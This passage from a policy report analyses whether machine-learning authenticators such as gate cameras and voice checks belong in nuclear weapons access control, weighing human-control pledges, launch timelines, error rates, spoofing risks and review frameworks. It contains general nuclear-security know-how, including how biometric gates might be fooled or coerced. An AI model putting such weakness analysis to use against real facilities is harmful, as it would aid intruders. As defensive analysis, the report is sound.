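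Officials widely agree that someone must answer for the result. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations agree that humans must remain responsible for decisions about using weapons. In March 2025 testimony that Shanahan quotes, the head of US Strategic Command promised that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans."

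Accountability does not require a person to decide each entry. If an automatic gate admits an impostor, the Air Force can hold the official who approved the gate responsible. People have been held responsible before for nuclear failures they did not prevent. After the Minot incident, the Air Force relieved several officers of their duties and withdrew the nuclear certification of dozens of airmen. In 2008, the defense secretary, Robert Gates, removed the Air Force's civilian and military leaders after a second failure, the mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan.

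Accountability improves the decision itself only if it makes people more careful. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, suggests that it can, because volunteers made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But accountability could have the opposite effect at a gate if guards expect blame for wrongly overruling the camera and none for wrongly agreeing with it, since they would then have a good reason to agree.

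A person who had no real control over a system can also be blamed when it fails. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A guard with five seconds to check each person and no information except a green light would be an example.

### What governments have promised

Most official promises about AI and nuclear weapons concern the decision to use the weapons. The table gives the key wording, as quoted by Lin, by Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) and in The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*.

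| Source of the promise | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions | Starting and ending nuclear use |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | The weapons, at the political level |
| France, UK and US, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Nuclear use |
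| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision to use them |
| US legislation, 2024 | "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the President's decisions |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | NC3 |
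| Russia, May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Nuclear weapons in general |
| United States, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Starting or ending nuclear use |
| India, October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | The decision to use them |

The American promise remains in place under a new president, but its wording has changed. The 2022 version applied to "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The 2026 version, from the US report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, omits that phrase. The omission could widen the promise, because an action no longer has to be critical to be covered, or weaken it, because the promise no longer refers to each action separately.

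Neither version mentions access systems, and whether either applies to an access system may depend on where the system is used. Suppose a missile crew has to pass a learned authenticator to reach its launch controls. If the authenticator refuses the crew after the President has given an order, it blocks the execution of his decision, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that a person must be able to intervene. The argument is much weaker for the gate of a storage site when the President has given no order.

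The British and Russian wording is broader, but "political control" suggests control by ministers rather than guards, and a "decisive role" for people still allows machines to play lesser roles. China's account of the Biden–Xi meeting is more explicit about technology than the American one, since it calls for human control "instead of AI", but both accounts cover only the decision to use the weapons. As Shanahan points out, the joint French, British and American text does not mention AI.

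The 2024 US law, section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025, comes closest to addressing access control. Besides the principle quoted in the table, it states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards through the way weapon systems function or through the validation of communications from command authorities. A system that authenticated the President's voice would probably fall under this. A gate camera might count as a safeguard, but the section does not define the term. The section is also a statement of policy and does not ban any particular system.

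The 2023 draft of a US-led declaration on military AI included a commitment to human control over nuclear use, but Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, notes that the published version omits it. However, the association's own *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) describes the declaration as still containing such a recommendation.

### UN votes and the position in late 2026

The UN resolution demands human control over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as a whole, not just launch decisions. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will put this into practice, if they have not already done so. It does not specify whether NC3 includes the locks and gates around weapons. A system that delivers unlock codes seems to be part of NC3, but a camera at a storage site does not seem to be.

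The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained. Several of these nine states had already promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, so the votes show that they were unwilling to endorse this broader text, not that they want machines in control.

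Talks since then have added little. A second resolution led to a three-day exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. Kimball called the exchange inconclusive. Separate negotiations on autonomous weapons ended in November with a promise of more talks within two years but no binding rules, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

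At a UN conference in December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

The military is using more AI. Kimball quotes the current head of STRATCOM as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, where they help analyze large streams of data. This is compatible with the promise to keep a human in the loop, but it means that AI has processed more of the information before the human sees it.

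### Meaningful human control

Lin explains why the promise to keep a human in the loop may mean little in such a case. He imagines a fully automated chain that takes in satellite and radar data and gives the national leader a confident recommendation. The leader makes the final decision, so a human is in the loop, but the leader's only information comes from the AI system. Lin prefers phrases such as *meaningful human control* or *appropriate levels of human judgment*. Neither has a fixed definition, but both at least draw attention to what the human is supposed to contribute.

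The Arms Control Association writes that a human in the loop historically had to verify and analyze information from the nuclear command system and deal with technical problems, as well as make the launch decision. It recommends keeping early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorize nuclear use, so that a person has to transfer the results from one to the other. The person may then notice an error, but will pass it on if they copy the results without checking them.

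The four premises give a workable test of whether human control at a gate is meaningful. The guard needs a source of information besides the camera, such as the work schedule or a conversation with the person. He has to be close enough to notice drunkenness or fear, and he needs time to ask a question and the authority to refuse a general. The record should include his name, his decision and what he knew when he made it. A site can check most of this by telling a correctly enrolled officer to act drunk or give the duress word at the gate, and seeing whether anyone stops him.

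## How planners can weigh the gains against the failures

Besides testing the guards, planners need to know whether the camera adds enough to justify its errors and the new attacks it makes possible. Supporters of AI in nuclear forces mostly promise speed and reliability. Planners can use public sources to estimate roughly how much of each an authenticator could provide.

### The launch timeline

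In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019), a former launch officer, gave unofficial estimates of how an American response to a Russian missile attack would unfold.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the attack is real |
| 4 to 9 | Officials notify the President and connect his advisers |
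| 9 to 10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs him on his options |
| 10 to 17 | The President deliberates while ground radars confirm the attack |
| 17 to 17.5 | He states his choice, and the Pentagon's command center checks his code |
| 18 to 20 | The command center writes and sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order; land-based crews also target and unlock their missiles and send the launch signals |
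| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35 to 40 | Submarines begin to launch |

Authentication takes up very little of this time. Stating the President's choice and checking his code together take half a minute, and *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) puts the check itself at a few seconds. Even if the crews spent half of their two minutes comparing codes, authentication would take little more than one of the first 22 minutes.

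A learned authenticator could save only a fraction of that minute. The crews check a coded message, which contains no face or voice for a model to recognize. The only time left to save is the few seconds the President takes to prove his identity. A model could analyze his voice while he spoke, but voices can now be cloned, so officials would still need his code and would save no time. A camera could slow them down, because a liveness check can take more than 20 seconds.

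Suppose, generously, that a model saved three seconds in every launch but wrongly refused the President 1% of the time, and that the fallback took two minutes. Refusals would add an average of 1.2 seconds per launch, so the model would still save time on average. But three extra seconds would be of little use, while a two-minute delay would take up a large part of the five minutes between the crews' launch signals and the first explosions.

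The President needs more time to think rather than a faster identity check. Blair's timeline gives him seven minutes, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimates that he would have two or three minutes at best to weigh his options. AI might give him more time by speeding up the work around the decision. TWZ reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in 2024 that he would like to bring a president new options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. That would save far more time than any authenticator could, but the gain would come from planning software.

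If the President orders a strike when no attack is under way, speed has no obvious value. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told the Federation of American Scientists that he would first ask what was happening and whether vital national interests were at stake. According to Blair, submarines would also delay if an order arrived without any earlier increase in alert, surfacing to confirm that it was valid.

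### Speed at a gate

Missile crews on alert and submarine crews on patrol are already at their posts when an order arrives, so a faster gate at a storage site would not help them launch sooner. A faster gate could help in the hours or days before an order, when tension is rising and the Air Force is loading weapons onto bombers.

Suppose 120 people have to enter a storage area for this work. If a guard spends 30 seconds on each, they need an hour. A camera that cuts this to 10 seconds each would save 40 minutes. That is useful but modest compared with the roughly eight hours that Blair says a loaded bomber needs to fly from the United States to the borders of its target country. A second guard at a second gate would save 30 minutes without machine learning.

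The saving also depends on how often the camera refuses people. If it wrongly refuses 1% of them and each refusal holds up the line for five minutes, the total rises only to about 26 minutes. But if everyone wears a protective mask and the camera refuses 30%, those 36 refusals add 180 minutes. The line then takes 200 minutes, more than three times as long as with the guard alone.

### Which failures it would prevent

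The strongest argument for a learned authenticator is that a good face or iris matcher is likely to stop more impostors with stolen or borrowed badges than a guard who doesn't know the staff. A camera could also recognize a technician who has forgotten her code. Planners can't easily estimate how many intrusions a matcher would prevent without knowing how often impostors try to enter weapons areas.

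Many of the known failures involved people who were authorized to be there. They include the airmen at Minot who loaded nuclear warheads by mistake and the crews whose launch panels reportedly showed eight zeros. Blair also says he knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. A system that recognized every officer in the room would not have caught that error, because the people who sent the order were authorized to send messages.

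An authenticator that checks the President's identity at the Pentagon, for example by his face, would also leave launch crews unable to verify that he gave the order. When the codes in a launch message match, crews assume that the order came from him. But the Pentagon's command center and its alternates hold all of those codes, so a match shows only that a command center sent the message.

Blair worried that hackers might fake a president's commands and authentication. He approved of a proposal to have the defense secretary confirm that any order for first use came from the president and the attorney general certify that it is legal. The proposal needs no new technology, and it adds a check on legality that no recognition system could provide. It would take longer than a code check, but a first strike seldom has to be launched within minutes.

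### Lin's six conditions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin lists six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky:

- **Low stakes.** Mistakes do little harm, as in predicting when a part needs maintenance, so people can gain experience safely.
- **A commercial counterpart.** Businesses are pursuing something similar, so the military can learn from their experience and borrow their measures of success.
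- **Time for review.** People can examine the output before acting on it, as they can when they select targets in advance but not when they select them in real time.
- **A clear ground truth.** There is a right answer against which to check the output. Judging somebody's intent fails this condition.
- **Separability.** People can continue to work competently if the AI fails.
- **A remedy for the worst failure.** People can recognize the failure and correct it without relying on the AI.

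Lin's example of a remedy is a way to disable a missile launched by accident. But according to the Federation of American Scientists, nobody can disarm or recall US missiles after launch.

The table applies the conditions to the four access points. All the entries are judgments, and the uses in the last two columns are hypothetical because Lin proposed AI only for certification and entry.

| Condition | Certification: AI flags files | Entry: AI compares faces at the gate | Launch order: AI recognizes the President | Unlocking: AI recognizes the person at the lock |
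|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Partly. A false flag costs a review, but a dangerous person whom it misses keeps access. | Partly. Other barriers remain, but an intruder could damage a weapon. | No. An error could delay a lawful order or support a false one. | No. An error could help a thief or stop an authorized crew. |
| Commercial counterpart | Partly. Civilian vetting is similar, but saboteurs are very rare. | Yes. Companies sell face recognition for doors. | Partly. Companies sell such checks, but few customers expect a state to imitate one famous person. | Partly. Phones unlock by face, but the owner can use a passcode instead. |
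| Time for review | Yes. Officials can usually take days. | Usually. During an alert, a guard may have only seconds. | Not under attack. The exchange takes about 30 seconds. | Not under attack. Missile crews have about two minutes. |
| Clear ground truth | Partly. An arrest is a fact, but trustworthiness is a judgment. | Yes. Staff can establish identity by other means. | Partly. He has one identity, but officials on a call may struggle to check it. | Partly. Identity has a right answer, but it does not settle authority. |
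| Separability | Yes. Officials can read files without it. | Yes, if guards and codes can run the gate. | Yes, if his code is still sufficient. | No, if engineers build it into the lock. |
| Remedy | Partly. Officials can reinstate a member but cannot undo sabotage. | Partly. The two-person rule and the PAL may still stop an intruder. | No. Nobody can recall a missile. | Mostly no. Only the weapon's other safety mechanisms remain. |

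Certification and entry are clearly the better uses of AI, which supports Lin's choice of them. Mistakes in recognizing the President or controlling the lock would be serious and difficult or impossible to correct.

Lin says that an application makes more sense the more conditions it meets, but also that the conditions have no common scale. Counting them is therefore only a rough guide. For example, being able to buy a voice checker commercially does not make up for being unable to recall a missile. Planners could instead treat some combinations as disqualifying, and refuse any use that has high stakes and no remedy, however well it meets the other conditions.

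None of the six conditions covers attempts to deceive the model. Software that predicts engine wear and software that recognizes faces at a gate might get similar marks, even though only the gate software has to deal with people trying to fool it. For access control, planners need to add a seventh condition, that the system still works when a capable enemy attacks it.

Planners should also check whether the conditions would still hold on the worst day they are planning for. At a gate, there is time for review on an ordinary day, but there may not be during an alert.

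### Three ways to connect the model

A model's effect depends heavily on its role at the gate. It can advise a guard, add a required check to the existing ones, or replace one of them.

If the camera only advises the guard, wrongful refusals need not increase much, because he can still admit people he recognizes. False acceptances fall if he questions everyone the camera rejects, but they can rise if a green light makes him less careful. The camera's own error rates don't show which effect is larger, so a site has to test the guard and the camera together. If the camera is off, the guard can work as he did before, as long as he has kept in practice.

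The other two designs are easier to compare with numbers. Take the code and the biometric from the earlier example of combined checks, and suppose that the biometric is a camera that also accepts 3.3% of good fakes, like one system in Homeland Security's tests. If the two checks fail independently, these are the chances of getting in:

| Person at the gate | Code alone | Code and camera | Camera alone |
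|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with no preparation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Thief who has the code | Certain | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attacker with a good fake | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30 |
| Attacker with both | Certain | 1 in 30 | 1 in 30 |
| Certified person, wrongly refused | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% |

If the gate requires the camera check as well as the code, every kind of attacker will find it harder to get in, but the gate will wrongly refuse three times as many staff. If the camera replaces the code, it will help against people who have stolen the code, but an attacker with a good fake will be about 3,300 times as likely to get in.

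If planners replaced the guard, the code would still stop most strangers, but nobody at the gate would notice if a technician was drunk or acting under threat.

If a camera added to a code check breaks down, the site can either keep the gate shut to everybody until somebody repairs the camera or open it on the code alone. Opening it on the code keeps the site working, but a thief who has the code can then get in by disabling the camera. If the camera has replaced the code, the site has no fallback unless it has kept issuing codes and training people to use them, which takes most of the effort of the old check without providing its protection.

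### How posture changes the answer

Lin argues that nobody can judge AI in nuclear command without considering a country's nuclear posture, meaning its forces, its plans for using them and how it controls them. For an authenticator, posture mainly determines how much harm wrongly refusing access does.

Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, put the American launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for submarines. If an authenticator refused a crew and the fallback took five minutes, a land-based crew would miss its schedule and, under attack, might lose its missiles. The same delay would not endanger a submarine's missiles, since, according to Blair, a submarine can wait months for instructions. For a bomber with an eight-hour flight ahead, the delay would hardly matter.

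The number of people a launch needs also matters. Suppose an authenticator wrongly refuses each officer 1% of the time. A land-based squadron needs two of its five crews, so a launch fails only if the authenticator blocks at least four. If the errors are independent, this happens about once in 1.3 million launches. A submarine launch reportedly requires four particular people, so the chance that the authenticator blocks it is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The squadron has little time to launch, but its spare crews make it less vulnerable to these errors than a submarine, which has plenty of time but few substitutes. A faulty update sent to all five crews would remove the squadron's advantage.

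Planners can also work out roughly how strict a threshold should be. Making it stricter is worthwhile if:

impostors per certified person × fall in false acceptance rate × harm of one intrusion > rise in false rejection rate × harm of one refusal

When NIST tested the IrisID algorithm, cutting false matches from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million raised wrongful refusals from 4.1% to 6.0%. If there is one impostor for every 10,000 certified people, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if an intrusion is at least 1.9 million times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. That may well be true at a storage site on a quiet day, where a refusal delays a technician by a few minutes and an intruder might reach a nuclear weapon. But at a missile launch center under attack, a refusal could block an authorized launch, and a planner who believes in prompt retaliation would find it hard to think of anything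 1.9 million times worse.

A country could make refusals less harmful by giving itself more time. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher notes that US policy already allows the President to "ride out" an attack and respond with the forces that survive. Under another proposal, he would decide during the attack but order the military to wait until a set hour. Dumbacher expects the military to resist this because it could weaken deterrence and worry allies. Either approach would leave time to resolve a refusal, which would do far more than a better camera to reconcile strict checks with the "always" requirement.

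Suppose a state's leaders worry more about a coup or a raid on a storage site than about a disarming strike. They don't plan to launch within minutes, so refusing a certified person does little harm. If they expect one impostor for every 100 certified people, the stricter setting is better once an intrusion is about 19,000 times as harmful as a refusal. They can reasonably choose that setting and keep the gate shut whenever the camera fails.

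But a strict camera would do little against the seizure they fear. Soldiers who storm a base can break down the gate or force a captured technician to look into the camera. If they capture the computer that holds the enrollment list, they can add themselves to it. But they can't force anyone at the base to reveal a code that only a distant headquarters holds. A learned authenticator would mainly help against a lone infiltrator, so this state would gain more from coded locks on the weapons and from storing warheads away from missiles.

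Other governments fear that a first strike will kill their leaders. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, advertises a discussion of why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. A device that recognizes the leader would not help after such a strike, whatever the merits of automation.

### Fail-safe reviews

Lin doubts that countries could verify an agreement to limit AI in nuclear systems. Inspectors would have to see the code actually running on a computer, and a government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Measures that each country can take alone are therefore more attractive.

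A fail-safe review is a regular, independent examination of a country's safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, points out that such reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification. The US Congress has already required one, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for a new generation of fail-safe reviews that account for AI. It argues that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. All three are doubtful for a machine-learning authenticator, because its error rates drift, guards tend to defer to it, and no site could run enough trials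 to prove the lowest error rates.

Governments may not want outsiders to review their nuclear arrangements. NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) describes a meeting in London in October 2024 where British officials discussed the idea. According to NTI (2026), they opposed an American-style independent review and said that Britain already reviews its own arrangements continuously and has the United States review them every year. They were cautiously interested in being more open. Since no country has to share its results, a review may improve safety without reassuring anyone else.

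A fail-safe review, like the Air Force's safety reviews, covers only the "never" half of the always/never requirement, so it would not replace a separate test of whether authorized people can get access to the weapons.

### A risk framework for AI

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a more technical proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, calls for testing each AI system for confabulation (when a generative model confidently presents false information), excessive human trust in the system, and weak information security. Testers would observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and would attack the system to see how it and its operators respond.

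Five organizations would write the framework, including STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the agency that maintains the warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal's modernization and has no members who specialize in AI.

The tests of human trust and security would suit a gate camera well, and the use of tired operators would cover a condition that most face-matching experiments omit. Confabulation is less relevant because a face matcher produces a score rather than text. The test should instead measure false acceptances and false rejections, using the site's own staff and equipment.

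Experts don't yet agree on which uses are risky. The FAS proposal puts tools that support decisions in the higher-risk group, while NTI's earlier *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* called them relatively low-risk. "Decision support" covers both a program that lists available aircraft and one that recommends a target, so the two groups may disagree partly because they had different tools in mind. "Access control" is just as broad, so a framework would be more useful if it assessed a specific design at a specific gate.

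### Restraint and the risks of refusing AI

At the 2025 symposium that TWZ covered, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said that if the military doesn't consider AI, "then we're going to lose." He thought speed was probably the most important benefit, because future networks will carry more data than people can process. On the same panel, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force acknowledged the risks but thought thorough testing and oversight could reduce them.

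Doing without AI can also leave known dangers in place. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. If it works, refusing to use it would mean accepting more false alarms. Similarly, if a camera would catch impostors that a guard misses, relying on the guard alone would mean accepting that risk.

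Neuman's argument is much weaker for access control than for communications. A country may gain an advantage in war by processing warning data faster than its enemy, but it loses nothing if the enemy has better cameras at the enemy's own storage sites. Planners are therefore not in a race and can wait for better evidence. Attackers can use AI too, but a guard can defeat many of their fakes without it by asking for a code.

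Critics would put the burden of proof on those who want to add AI. Dumbacher argues that the Pentagon should add it only where doing so brings important benefits for stability and reassurance, not just because it can. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. He also proposes moving away from plans for prompt retaliation and creating automated "firebreaks" to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

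The case for restraint draws partly on conventional war. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people during a campaign in which the US military used AI to help identify targets. She presents it as a warning against acting on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. A guard who admits someone because a gate camera's system shows a green light is also acting on an assessment he hasn't checked.

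The Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry to use AI with nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work, although some work continued on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications. Planners could use the time to test a camera at one storage site without connecting it to the gate. After a year that included exercises in protective gear and visits from testers with borrowed badges, they would know how many impostors the camera caught that the guards missed, and how many authorized staff it would have locked out.
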